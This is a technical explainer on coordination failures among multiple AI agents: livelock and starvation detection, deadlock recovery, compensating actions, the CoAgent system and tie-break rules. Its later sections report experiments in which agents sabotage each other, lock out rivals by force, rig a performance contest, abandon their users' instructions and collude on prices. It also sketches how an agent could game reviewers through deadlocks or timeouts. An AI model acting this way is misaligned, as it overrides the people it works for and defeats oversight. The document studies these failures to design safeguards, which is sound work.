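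The fingerprint needs to leave out the time and the version number, or no two states will ever match. It also needs to cover more than the settings, or a healthy agent that processes a long queue without changing them will trigger the alarm.

Most published detectors compare an agent's actions instead. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that fingerprints each tool call and its exact inputs, and catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. Its developers added it after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. This works well for such simple loops but fails as soon as the inputs vary. If the deployment agent in the logging dispute called its settings file "logs-v2" in round 4, an exact match would treat the change as new.

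Comparing the words of successive messages is more tolerant of rewording, but it still misses some repeats and flags some messages that aren't repeats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent's reasoning as stagnant when the Jaccard similarity between two consecutive steps is above 75%. For words, Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the security agent writes "The release must log every request before approval" and then "Approval requires that the release log every request". The sentences mean the same thing, but they share only six of ten words, so their similarity is 60% and the detector misses the repeat.

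If the security agent moves from "The release must keep request logs for nine days" to "The release must keep request logs for two days", the sentences share eight of their ten distinct words. The detector reports stagnation at this 80% overlap, although the agent has made a large concession.

A more reliable method is to record each objection in a fixed form that names the agent, the rule and the disputed setting. Rounds 1 and 3 then contain the same entry, even if the security agent words its complaint differently, and rounds 2 and 4 contain another, so the pattern is complete by round 4. An agent could still cite a different rule each time, so the monitor should also count how often the agents reverse a setting. Logging goes off, on, off and on again, and a program can count these three reversals without interpreting any text.

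*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer by clicking and scrolling, first uses fixed rules to detect repeated clicks near the same point, repeated scrolling or waiting, and recurring patterns of two to four actions. If a rule matches, a model must confirm that the next action would continue a loop without progress. The same arrangement would suit the logging dispute, because a model can recognise that two objections mean the same thing but would be expensive to run after every message.

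### Requiring measurable progress

A monitor can also check for progress instead of repetition. The designer chooses a number that should fall as the agents approach their goal, such as the number of open objections or failing tests, and limits how many rounds can pass without a new low. In the logging dispute the number stays at 1, so a limit of four rounds is reached in round 5, even if the agents keep changing their wording.

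The monitor must compare the number of open objections with its lowest value so far. If the number goes from 3 to 2, back to 3 and down to 2 again, the second fall only matches the earlier low and shouldn't renew the budget. With this rule, a dispute that starts with six open objections and has a budget of four rounds must end or raise an alarm within 24 rounds.

The number also has to track real progress. The security agent could combine three objections into one, or the deployment agent could delete a failing test, and the total would fall even though nothing had been fixed. Some useful work, such as a long search for the cause of a fault, produces no visible improvement for hours. A designer can set the budget from the longest gaps between improvements in successful runs, and set a larger budget for slow kinds of work.

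Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends similar rules for agents that share a store of notes. These agents can keep responding to each other's findings and comments without reaching a conclusion. Anthropic suggests stopping after a set time, after several cycles without new findings, or when a designated agent decides that the notes contain a good enough answer. Agents can nearly always write something new, so someone has to define what counts as a finding.

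Locks and version control don't prevent livelock. Lyu and colleagues found a livelock while designing CoAgent, their system for preventing conflicts between agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with incompatible instructions for the same program repeatedly sabotaged one another's versions.

### How often agents repeat themselves

In an early attempt to count such failures, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) developed a classification called MAST and applied it to 1,642 records of teams of agents at work. Repeating steps made up 15.7% of the failures they found, and not recognising when to stop made up another 12.4%. The models they studied are now old, so these figures are a better guide to what can go wrong than to current rates.

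MAST is also based on teams that shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, doesn't arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation. The logging dispute shows that such agents can still loop as a group, even if none of them repeats a step within its own task. A reviewer who checks each agent's log for step repetition could miss the loop.

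Repetition remained common in later tests, but the rate varied widely between models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted how often an agent made exactly the same tool call at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%. In one case, the second model produced a message that it was giving up, then kept repeating it.

Repetition can also be part of successful work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carried out investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of their successful runs and 59% of their failed ones. An alarm that stopped every run with a repeated step would have interrupted most of the successes. This is a strong reason to require evidence of a lack of progress, as well as repetition, before stopping a run.

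### Searching the code for loops without a limit

Developers can find some endless loops before the agents run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent system's source code for "infinite agentic loops", which can keep calling models, tools or other agents without any firm limit.

IAL-Scan first translates code from eight common agent frameworks into one standard description of its loops, model calls, stored messages and limits. It then connects these elements into a graph and searches for circular paths. Some are hard for a programmer to see because two agents may pass work back and forth through the framework without a loop written in the code. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers each path that repeatedly costs money or adds to the stored conversation.

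A model's own decision to stop doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on turns within one agent's task if another agent can keep restarting it. When the model in one of NVIDIA's published assistants gave an empty answer, the program added a request for a real answer to the conversation and called the model again. Nothing limited the number of retries, and the conversation grew with each one.

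Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. It found 340 suspicious loops in 264 of them, and a language model then reduced these to 74 reports. Two researchers examined each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, IAL-Scan had missed an existing limit. The most common faults were missing limits on retries (17), on repeated tool calls (16) and on turns in conversations between agents (14).

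Hou and colleagues confirmed a loop when they found no effective limit in the code, which doesn't show that any of these systems ever ran out of control. The affected projects were 0.7% of the total, but the true share is higher because IAL-Scan misses some loops. The researchers checked the extra alerts from two other methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, but they didn't search the remaining projects by hand.

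The language model that filters the results also gives different output from run to run. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same 340 loops, it kept 68 of the confirmed failures in one run, 64 in another and 60 in a third. A developer checking a single project could skip the filter, because the 264 projects with suspicious loops had an average of 1.3 each, few enough to inspect by hand. One in five of those loops was a real fault.

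IAL-Scan is designed not to flag loops that have a limit, even if the agents achieve nothing in them. If the logging dispute had a limit of 1,000 rounds, the code would pass the scan, and the agents could still argue for all 1,000 rounds. Stopping the dispute earlier would require measuring progress during the run.

### Measuring how long each agent waits

Starvation is easy to overlook because the system as a whole is productive. Suppose the cluster receives 1,000 requests in a day. It serves 999 of them in a minute each, and the cost agent's request is still open after 24 hours. The average wait, including the open request, is 2.4 minutes. If the monitor counts only finished requests, the average is one minute and the starved agent doesn't appear in the figures.

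Bounded waiting is a stronger guarantee that, once an agent makes a request, the system will grant at most a fixed number B of other agents' requests before granting that one. If three agents take strict turns, B is 2. A monitor can count how often others overtake each open request and raise an alarm when the count exceeds B. If B is 10 and the cost agent asks for its hour of computing, the alarm sounds when the eleventh release job goes ahead of it.

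The monitor should also track the age of each agent's oldest open request. If one release job runs all night, no other agent overtakes the cost agent, but the cost agent still doesn't get its hour. The monitor has to keep both figures separately for each agent, because many satisfied requests from one agent can hide another's long wait.

Agents can make matters worse by sending requests too often. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, one program sends 108,000 requests an hour, so a handful of agents could reach that total in a few hours.

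This was severe congestion, but it may not have been starvation. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs each agent got. If the 117 jobs were spread evenly, every agent made some progress, and many of the rejected requests may have been repeated attempts to submit the same job. A count of accepted jobs and the longest wait for each agent would have shown whether any agent starved.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for such a system, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate. Software can remove the reason to ask repeatedly by giving each job a place in the queue that repeat requests don't improve, and notifying the agent when its turn comes. The system should also rotate between agents instead of between requests, or an agent that submits a thousand different jobs will still delay everyone else.

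The queue also prevents false livelock alarms. An agent that asks for the same job 30 times a second repeats itself exactly, so a loop detector might shut it down as stuck when it is only waiting its turn. If the queue records the agent's wait instead, the monitor can read what the agent needs and how many others have gone ahead of it.

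## Interrupting an agent and undoing its work

Once a monitor finds a deadlock, the system has to interrupt at least one of the agents in it, known as the victim. The system stops the victim, undoes its unfinished changes, hands what it held to the agents waiting for it, and lets the victim try again. The system has to undo the victim's changes to a database before releasing it, because otherwise the next agent could build on data that is about to disappear, and the system would have to undo that agent's work too.

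The victim doesn't always have to lose all its work. Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan, in *Database System Concepts*, recommend rolling it back only as far as necessary to break the deadlock. On the cluster, the deployment agent could give up the test environment but keep the version it has built.

### Choosing the victim

*Two Phase Locking*, another chapter of the textbook by Bernstein and colleagues, recommends cancelling the task that is least wasteful to cancel. That depends on how much work the task has done, how many changes the system would have to undo and how close the task is to finishing. A task that belongs to several circles is an especially good choice, because cancelling it breaks them all.

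Simpler rules use only one of these factors, or a fixed priority, and each can starve an agent. Suppose the cost agent's nightly report keeps getting into deadlocks with release jobs:

| Rule | Why the report can keep losing |
|---|---|
| Cancel the task that started last | Each restart makes the report the newest task again |
| Cancel the task that would lose the least work | Each restart sets its progress back to zero |
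| Cancel the task with the lowest priority | Its priority never rises, and there is always another release job |

The usual way to keep the same job from being cancelled repeatedly is to count its past cancellations. Silberschatz and colleagues include that count when choosing which job to cancel. Suppose each job's score is the number of minutes of work it would lose, plus 20 for each earlier cancellation, and the system cancels the job with the lower score. If the report job has always run for 5 minutes when it deadlocks with a release job that has run for 60, its score is 5, then 25, then 45. It is cancelled all three times, but at the fourth deadlock its score is 65, so the system cancels the release job instead.

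Large tasks need this protection most. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of the number of objects a task uses. By that estimate, an agent that locks twice as many files would deadlock 16 times as often.

When agents run on several machines, two controllers may find the same circle of waiting agents and each cancel a different one. To prevent this, all the controllers should use the same rule and the same information to choose which agent to cancel, and one controller should confirm the choice before any of them acts on it.

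### Deciding by age

Two rules from database engineering, wait-die and wound-wait, prevent circles from forming at all. The system gives each task a timestamp when it starts. When one agent requests something that another holds, the system compares their timestamps to decide whether the requester may wait. Suppose the deployment agent started its task at 10:00 and the security agent started its task at 10:05:

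| Request | Wait-die | Wound-wait |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment agent (older) requests something the security agent holds | The deployment agent waits | The system cancels the security agent's task |
| The security agent (younger) requests something the deployment agent holds | The system cancels the security agent's task | The security agent waits |

Suppose the deployment agent holds the test environment, the security agent holds a database, and each needs what the other has. The deployment agent's task is older. Under wait-die, the deployment agent requests the database and waits. When the security agent requests the environment, the system cancels the security agent's task and gives the database to the deployment agent. Under wound-wait, the system cancels the security agent's task as soon as the deployment agent requests the database. The deployment agent keeps its work in both cases.

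Under wait-die, an agent waits only for agents with younger tasks. Each arrow in the wait-for graph therefore points to a younger task, so a path along the arrows can never return to its start. Under wound-wait, each arrow points to an older task, which rules out a cycle in the same way.

The cancelled task must keep its original timestamp. Suppose the security agent restarts its task at 10:20 but keeps its timestamp of 10:05. Only tasks from before 10:05 can outrank it, and no more of those can appear. Once they have finished, the security agent's task is the oldest and neither rule can cancel it. If it got a new timestamp of 10:20, a task from 10:10 could get it cancelled again. After another restart at 10:40, a task from 10:30 could do the same, and this might continue forever.

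Giving a task a new priority when it restarts can also produce a livelock between just two agents. *Two Phase Locking* gives an example in which a task gets a higher number each time it restarts, and the system cancels any task that requests something held by a task with a higher number. The deployment agent has number 1 and holds the environment, while the security agent has number 2 and holds the database. The deployment agent requests the database, is cancelled, restarts with number 3 and takes the environment again. The security agent then requests the environment, is cancelled, restarts with number 4 and takes the database again, so each agent holds what it held at the start.

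Wait-die can cancel the same young task several times while an older agent holds the resource that task needs. Wound-wait usually makes a restarted task wait instead, but it can cancel a task that is almost finished. It can also interrupt an agent at any moment, perhaps halfway through a change to a live system. Wait-die cancels a task only when its agent requests a resource, so it is easier to apply to agents that act on the outside world.

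Both rules also cancel tasks when there is no deadlock. Under wait-die, a young agent could lose 40 minutes of work because it requested an environment that an older agent was about to release. If deadlocks are rare and restarts lose a lot of work, it is less wasteful to let agents wait and cancel one only after finding a circle of waiting agents.

### Why restarting an agent costs more

A database can easily cancel a transaction because transactions are usually short and the database can restore the old values. Restarting an agent may discard minutes or hours of work, and the agent's changes may already have affected the outside world. Lyu and colleagues point out that the software managing the agents can't roll back a live cluster or another company's service on its own.

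A restarted agent may also solve the task differently, as Zheng and colleagues found with coding agents. The system therefore needs a record of what the first run did, since it can't infer what to undo from the second.

### Compensating actions

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier action without restoring everything to its previous state. Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of airline bookings. Suppose a flight has 80 bookings and an agent adds one, making 81. Five other customers then book, making 86. To cancel the agent's booking, the system subtracts one and leaves 85. If it restored the old total of 80, it would erase the other customers' bookings.

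The paper "Sagas" defines a saga as a long task made up of steps that can each finish and release what they used before the next begins. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. The system guarantees that either all the steps finish, or it runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order. If the task stops after step 3, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁.

The system can also save the task's state between steps, so that a failed task doesn't have to restart from the beginning. Suppose a task has six 20-minute steps and the system saves its state after step 3. If the task fails after step 5, the system undoes steps 5 and 4 and then repeats them, which takes 40 minutes instead of the 100 it would take to repeat all five steps.

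Sagas reduce waiting, but other agents can see a saga's results before it finishes. Suppose the deployment agent rents ten machines as one step of a release. The cost agent sees the higher bill and refuses the security agent's request for a scan. If the deployment agent then cancels the release and returns the machines, the refusal still stands. The system should tell the cost agent that the reason for its refusal no longer applies.

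Some effects remain even when a compensating action succeeds:

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten machines | Return to the previous number | The bill for the time they ran |
| Install new settings | Reinstall the old settings | Errors that customers met in between |
| Delete a database | Restore a copy saved beforehand | Requests that failed while it was missing |
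| Send an email outside the company | None | The recipient may already have read it |
| Make a payment | None that the agent controls | The money is gone unless the recipient returns it |

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of compensation methods, notes that there is still no standard theory of compensation. A designer has to decide what remedy is sufficient for each action. An apology may be enough for an email sent to a customer twice, but not for one that contained a password.

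An agent should obtain every resource and approval it needs before taking an irreversible action, and should avoid waiting for anything afterwards. An agent that isn't waiting can't be part of a circle of agents waiting for one another, so the system never has to cancel its task to break a deadlock. If the deployment agent must email customers about a release, it should send the email last.

### Repairing only the affected work

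Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent so that most conflicts require neither a lock nor a restart. Agents work at the same time, and software between them and the cluster tracks what each tool call reads and changes. If one agent changes something that another has relied on, the software notifies the other agent. That agent's language model then determines whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on the old information.

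Notices alone can cause a livelock. Suppose two settings, x and y, both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If every change triggers a notice to the other agent, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, the first sets x to 1, and so on. Each agent responds correctly to the latest change, but the exchange never ends. Either agent could easily have finished if it had run before the other started.

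CoAgent prevents this by giving the agents a fixed order at launch, while still letting them work at the same time. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. In the example, the first agent sets x to 4 and doesn't react to later changes in y. The second may initially set y to 4, based on the old x, but after the notice it changes y to 2 and stops.

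Agents don't always act in their assigned order, so the software applies two further rules:

- When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents before it in the order but not by agents after it. The software can use saved copies for this.
- If an earlier agent makes a change after a later agent has already changed the same thing, the software puts the changes in the right order. It may undo the later change first and notify the later agent, which decides whether to repeat it. If the later change would simply have overwritten the earlier one, the software leaves it in place.

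In CoAgent, each tool has one part that saves what the system would need to reverse an action, one that carries out the action and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy. If an action can't be reversed, as with a payment, CoAgent holds it until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This prevents a payment based on information that an earlier agent might still change, but an earlier agent that never finishes could block the payment indefinitely. An operator needs a way to remove such an agent from the order, undo its changes and notify the later agents before releasing the payment.

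### How well CoAgent worked

The canary conflict, in which one agent copied a bad software image before another had repaired it, shows the difference in practice. Lyu and colleagues ran the same task under five methods:

| Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | The trial copy kept the bad image |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Correct, after a deadlock and a restart |
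| Abort-and-retry | 63.7 seconds | Correct, after discarding about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct, after one small repair |

Under two-phase locking, the canary agent and the repair agent both read widely at the start and locked what they read. Each then needed to change something the other had locked, and they deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system cancelled the canary agent's work. When the canary agent restarted, it had to wait again for the repair agent to finish.

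Under abort-and-retry, agents work without locks, but an agent must start over if another has changed something it read. With CoAgent, the canary agent received a notice that the image had changed, checked it and corrected the trial copy with a single command. The rest of its work was still valid. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after the image changed, compared with about 29 seconds for the abort and restart.

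Across all ten workloads, two-phase locking deadlocked so often that it was barely faster than running the agents one after another. Compared with running them one after another, abort-and-retry was 0.93 times as fast and used 1.83 times as many tokens, while CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination usually got the wrong result and were about 1.5 times as fast, so CoAgent kept most of the possible gain in speed.

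The locking method in this test used CoAgent's reverse actions to undo a victim's work. Recovering from the same deadlocks would be harder in a system without such actions. The test was also small, with two agents per workload and one model, DeepSeek v4 flash. With more agents, each change could require more notices and repairs.

CoAgent's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. Each agent would complete its task if it worked alone from a suitable starting state, and every possible order of the agents provides such a state.
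2. Agents change shared things only through registered tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and they read each notice before acting again.
3. An agent that receives a notice correctly judges which parts of its work the change affects, and repairs them.

The third assumption failed in five of the 100 trials, when an agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If a cluster had 20 such conflicts a day, a 5% error rate would mean about one bad result a day. Unlike a deadlock, this failure may raise no alarm, because the agent reports success. A program should therefore check important results directly, for example by comparing the trial copy's image with the approved one.

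The second assumption rules out unrestricted use of a command line, because the software can't determine in advance everything a command will change. Lyu and colleagues addressed this with another agent that builds registered tools on request. The agent built 25 tools over 71 cluster-management tasks. Twelve of these tools made changes, and all twelve had a working reverse action.

An agent using these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an unrestricted command line, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the list of tools, which gave the agent clues about what to check (it included a tool for comparing network ports, for example). The experiment shows that restricting agents to reversible tools needn't make them less capable, but it doesn't show that the ability to undo changes caused the improvement.

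### When recovery causes the next deadlock

Resolving one deadlock can create another. Müller describes this problem among mobile robots, citing 2001 work by Jäger and Nebel. A system changes which robot waits for which, but the new arrangement leads to a second deadlock, and resolving that one brings back the first. The robots keep receiving new instructions, so the repeated deadlocks form a livelock.

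*Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) presents a robot controller that treats a robot as stuck if it has hardly moved for a set number of steps. In one version, the controller temporarily rotates the direction of the robot's goal by 90 degrees so that the robot moves aside. The robots may still go from one deadlock to another, so the method can't guarantee that they will all reach their goals.

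*The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) describes a stricter method that moves the robots through three planned phases. The robots rotate around one another before heading for their goals again, and the paper proves that they won't fall back into deadlock. The proof relies on the robots' known equations of motion, and the method covers only the type of deadlock observed in the tests. A language model's next action is much harder to predict, so a similar guarantee would have to come from the software that controls the model.

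On the cluster, a careless restart could recreate a deadlock immediately. Suppose the deployment agent holds the test environment and is waiting for the database, while the security agent holds the database and is waiting for the environment. The system cancels the security agent's task and releases the database, but the security agent restarts and takes it again before the deployment agent can. The system should instead give the database directly to the deployment agent and make the security agent wait until the deployment agent has finished with both resources.

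Before changing who waits for whom, a program can try the change on a copy of the wait-for graph and check for new circles. This won't catch circles that depend on later requests, so the system should also limit how many times it tries to recover from the same conflict. Lyu and colleagues stopped a trial and counted it as a failure once the system had cancelled the same victim five times in a row.

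### Objections should outlive the reviewer

Cancelling a reviewing agent is riskier than taking back a resource. Taking the test environment from the deployment agent mainly delays its work. But if the system cancels the security agent after it has found a vulnerability in a release, its objection may be lost and the release may go ahead. This concern and the safeguards that follow come from reasoning about how vetoes work, not from experiments.

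When a database cancels a transaction, it usually removes the transaction from the wait-for graph and deletes its locks. If software follows this procedure and treats an objection as another lock, it will mistakenly delete the objection too. This ends the deadlock but also removes the reason the release had to wait.

A security agent that objected to a release may miss the fault when it is restarted and reviews the release again. Each restart therefore gives a bad release another chance to pass, just as repeated requests for approval do. A deployment agent could exploit this by causing deadlocks until the security agent approved.

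The system should therefore save each objection outside the reviewer's memory as soon as the reviewer raises it. The record should include the release version, the fault, the evidence for it and the rule it breaks. If the system cancels the reviewer, the objection stays open and the restarted reviewer receives the record. An unfinished review should count as a missing verdict, even if the reviewer hadn't yet found a problem.

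CoAgent's ordering rules would need an exception for objections. If the deployment agent came before the security agent in the order, it wouldn't see an objection the security agent added later and could publish the release as if no review had taken place. A designer could divide the work into three tasks, so that the deployment agent prepares the release, the security agent reviews it, and the deployment agent publishes it only after the review. The software that publishes releases should also check the current list of objections directly, and the system should never remove an objection while undoing other work.

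Reviewers sometimes object by mistake, so a system with permanent objections needs a way to close them other than restarting the reviewer. The reviewer can withdraw an objection and give a reason, or confirm that a new version fixes the fault. If the reviewer no longer exists, another qualified reviewer or a human should examine the evidence. The objection shouldn't expire automatically, because the deployment agent could then get an unsafe release through by waiting for the reviewer to crash.

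## Breaking ties without rewarding force

Undoing one agent's work frees whatever it held, but the agents may still have incompatible goals. A tie-break is the rule or event that settles a conflict the agents haven't resolved by agreement. If the designer doesn't choose one, the agent that acts first, asks most often or shuts the others out will usually get its way.

A tie-break is unsafe if it has any of these faults:

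- It favours the most forceful or impatient agent. If the cluster hands the test environment to whichever agent asks most often, every agent has a reason to send requests constantly.
- It discards a safety objection that nobody has examined. A coin toss between "publish" and "wait" can publish a release before anyone looks at the hole the security agent reported.
- It takes an irreversible step. An agent that loses a draw over the order of two tests can win the next one, but no later draw brings back a deleted database.
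- One of the parties can rig it. An agent that picks the criteria, the moment or the arbiter can often pick the result.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested what happens when agents in conflict have no tie-break. Its researchers gave three copies of a model a machine each, plus access to a fourth machine that ran a Python program. They told each copy to move the program to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The copies didn't know about one another at first. The researchers ran 120 of these episodes with each model, watching the copies for four hours each time.

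Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own software to protect it. The episodes ended in one of four ways:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent settled the matter by taking away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
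| Truce | All three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when the time ran out |

The results differed sharply between models. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) adds two percentages for the older models, but these are less certain than the rest because Hyrax sells code-checking software and took its information from press coverage.

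| Model | How the 120 episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Most ended by force (61%, according to Hyrax) or never settled |
| Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force (60%, according to Hyrax) or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, some by force that the agent later reversed |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, some after a lockout that the agent later reversed |

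For Mythos 5, 98% is about 118 of the 120 episodes, and it describes only how they ended. In some of them, one agent had already locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. An agent that has just shown it can lock out its rivals negotiates from a strong position, so a truce reached this way may still reward force. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at cooperating, and can resort to force sooner.

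The agents' reasoning suggests why force appealed to them. One copy of Mythos Preview considered removing the others' administrator rights. It recognised that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. Because it had full control of the shared machine and no rule for settling the conflict, it could present locking the others out as the responsible choice.

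The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose* (2026) describes the experiment as closer to a stress test than to normal use. The researchers gave the agents contradictory tasks and the power to lock one another out, two conditions that rarely occur together. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can escalate and end, but the 98% figure doesn't predict how often agents in ordinary use would reach a truce. Every agent was a Claude model facing copies of itself, and agents from different companies might find it harder to recognise one another's motives.

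### The contest that Rust was likely to win

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. This is a good way to end a conflict because it returns the decision to somebody with the authority to make it.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead settled the matter themselves by testing the program's performance in each language and agreeing to keep the winner. In one episode, the Rust agent had worked out beforehand that Rust would probably win. It described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted their loss and abandoned their users' instructions.

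An agent can rig a contest like this without falsifying any measurement. Suppose the three versions earn these scores out of ten:

| Version | Speed | Memory use | Ease of maintenance for the present staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Go | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| TypeScript | 5 | 4 | 10 |

If only speed and memory use count, Rust wins with 19 points to Go's 15 and TypeScript's 9. If maintenance counts equally with them, Go wins with 22 points to Rust's 21 and TypeScript's 19. If only maintenance counts, TypeScript wins. Whoever chooses the criteria can therefore decide which language wins, even if all the scores are honest.

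The criteria have to come from someone who doesn't gain from them, preferably before the agents start work. Letting each agent nominate a criterion and drawing one at random wouldn't make the contest more informative, because each agent would nominate a criterion it expected to win on, and the draw would just pick a winner by lot.

### Whether a truce serves the users

According to the blog post, the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. That is a little unfair to the agents. The shared program could be moved to only one of the three languages, so at least two users would have been disappointed however the conflict ended.

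More seriously, the agents made a choice that belonged to their users. One user might have wanted Go because the staff already knew it, and another might have wanted TypeScript because the company's website used it. Choosing by a performance test takes neither reason into account. Once the users learned of the conflict, they might even have decided to keep the program in Python. Anthropic counts both contests and requests for human help as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often the agents protected their users' interests.

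The contest still had some merit, because if nobody had been available to decide, one working version would have been more useful than three agents destroying one another's work. The agents could have kept that benefit by treating the result as provisional. They could have saved the Python original and all three new versions, which would have taken little storage, and told every user which version was running, who had proposed the criteria and how to reverse the choice.

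The same problem arises on the cluster if the security agent drops an objection in exchange for computing time. An operator should therefore check agreements against the original instructions, and shouldn't assume that fewer disputes alone mean an improvement.

### Objections about preference and objections about harm

Agents can settle a dispute by chance when it is about preference. If the deployment and cost agents both want the test environment at 2 a.m., the loser can have it at 3 a.m., and over many nights each will win about half the draws. But if the security agent objects that a release would expose customers' passwords, winning the next draw doesn't make up for losing this one, and the customers who would be harmed had no part in the draw.

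Repeating a draw makes the danger worse, as repeating a request for approval does. If the deployment agent can demand another coin toss whenever it loses, it has a 94% chance of winning within four tosses.

A lottery can still be useful once a program has removed the harmful options. Suppose the cost, deployment and security agents still want to keep logs for 2, 5 and 9 days, and the law requires at least 7. The program rejects anything below 7, so the first two agents both propose 7 and the security agent proposes 9. If no agent objects that either option is harmful, a lottery between 7 and 9 is fair and safe.

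Agents have a reason to present a preference as a harm, because objections based on harm aren't settled by the lottery. The software should therefore require an agent that claims harm to state who would be harmed, how, and what the evidence is. A reviewer outside the dispute can then check whether the claim is plausible. The objection should stand until the reviewer has finished.

A warning of harm can also be mistaken for a preference. For example, a cost agent's complaint about the bill sounds like a preference even when the spending would exhaust the budget and shut down the service.

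### Eight tie-breaks compared

Each common tie-break solves a real problem, and an agent can exploit each of them:

| Rule | What it gains | How an agent can game it | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | An immediate, predictable answer | The top-ranked agent claims that every dispute falls within its field | A lower-ranked agent reports a harm, or keeps losing until it starves |
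| Lottery | Equal chances, however forceful an agent is | It enters several times or demands another draw | The objection concerns harm |
| Rotation | Equal turns without luck | It saves contentious requests for its own turn, or provokes trivial disputes to use up another agent's turn | The objection concerns harm, or an emergency arises out of turn |
| Auction | The agent that values the resource most gets it | It agrees on bids with others or draws on a richer owner's budget | An agent would have to buy the right to raise a safety objection |
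| Majority override | One stubborn or mistaken agent can't stop the group | It adds copies of itself to the vote | Only one agent has the decisive evidence |
| Timeout to yes | Waiting always ends | It keeps the reviewer busy until the deadline | The action is harmful or irreversible |
| Timeout to no | Nothing new happens without consent | It stalls whenever it likes things as they are | The present state is itself dangerous |
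| Outside arbiter | Somebody can examine the evidence | It misleads the arbiter or chooses a sympathetic one | The arbiter shares the parties' blind spots or has no time to check |

A lottery should give each agent one entry, however many requests it sends. If the deployment agent had eight entries and the other two agents had one each, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 80%.

Agents can hold a fair draw even if there is no program they all trust to run it. Suppose three agents are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each picks one of those numbers, adds a long string of random characters and publishes a cryptographic hash of the whole text. Once all the hashes are public, the agents reveal their numbers and strings, add up the numbers and divide by three. The remainder identifies the winner. If they picked 2, 1 and 2, the sum is 5 and the remainder is 2, so agent 2 wins. The hashes prevent an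 agent from changing its number after seeing the others, and an agent that refuses to reveal its number should lose.

This works only if at least one agent's number is really random and stays secret until the reveal. Agents may make the same choice, as in an early run of another Anthropic experiment, where 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. If three copies of one model pick 1 every time, the remainder is 0 and the same agent always wins. Ordinary software should therefore generate the numbers.

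Auctions are vulnerable to collusion. Suppose a slot on a machine is worth 10, 8 and 3 credits to three agents, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent acting alone does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it, so the first agent wins and pays 8. If the first two agree that the second will bid nothing, the first pays only 3. Anthropic found that agents collude readily in a different kind of market, where between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Sealed bids that stay secret afterwards would make such collusion harder.

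Letting a majority overrule a single agent can discard evidence that only that agent has. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had enough information but failed to use it. A two-to-one vote against the security agent is therefore a poor guide to whether a release is safe.

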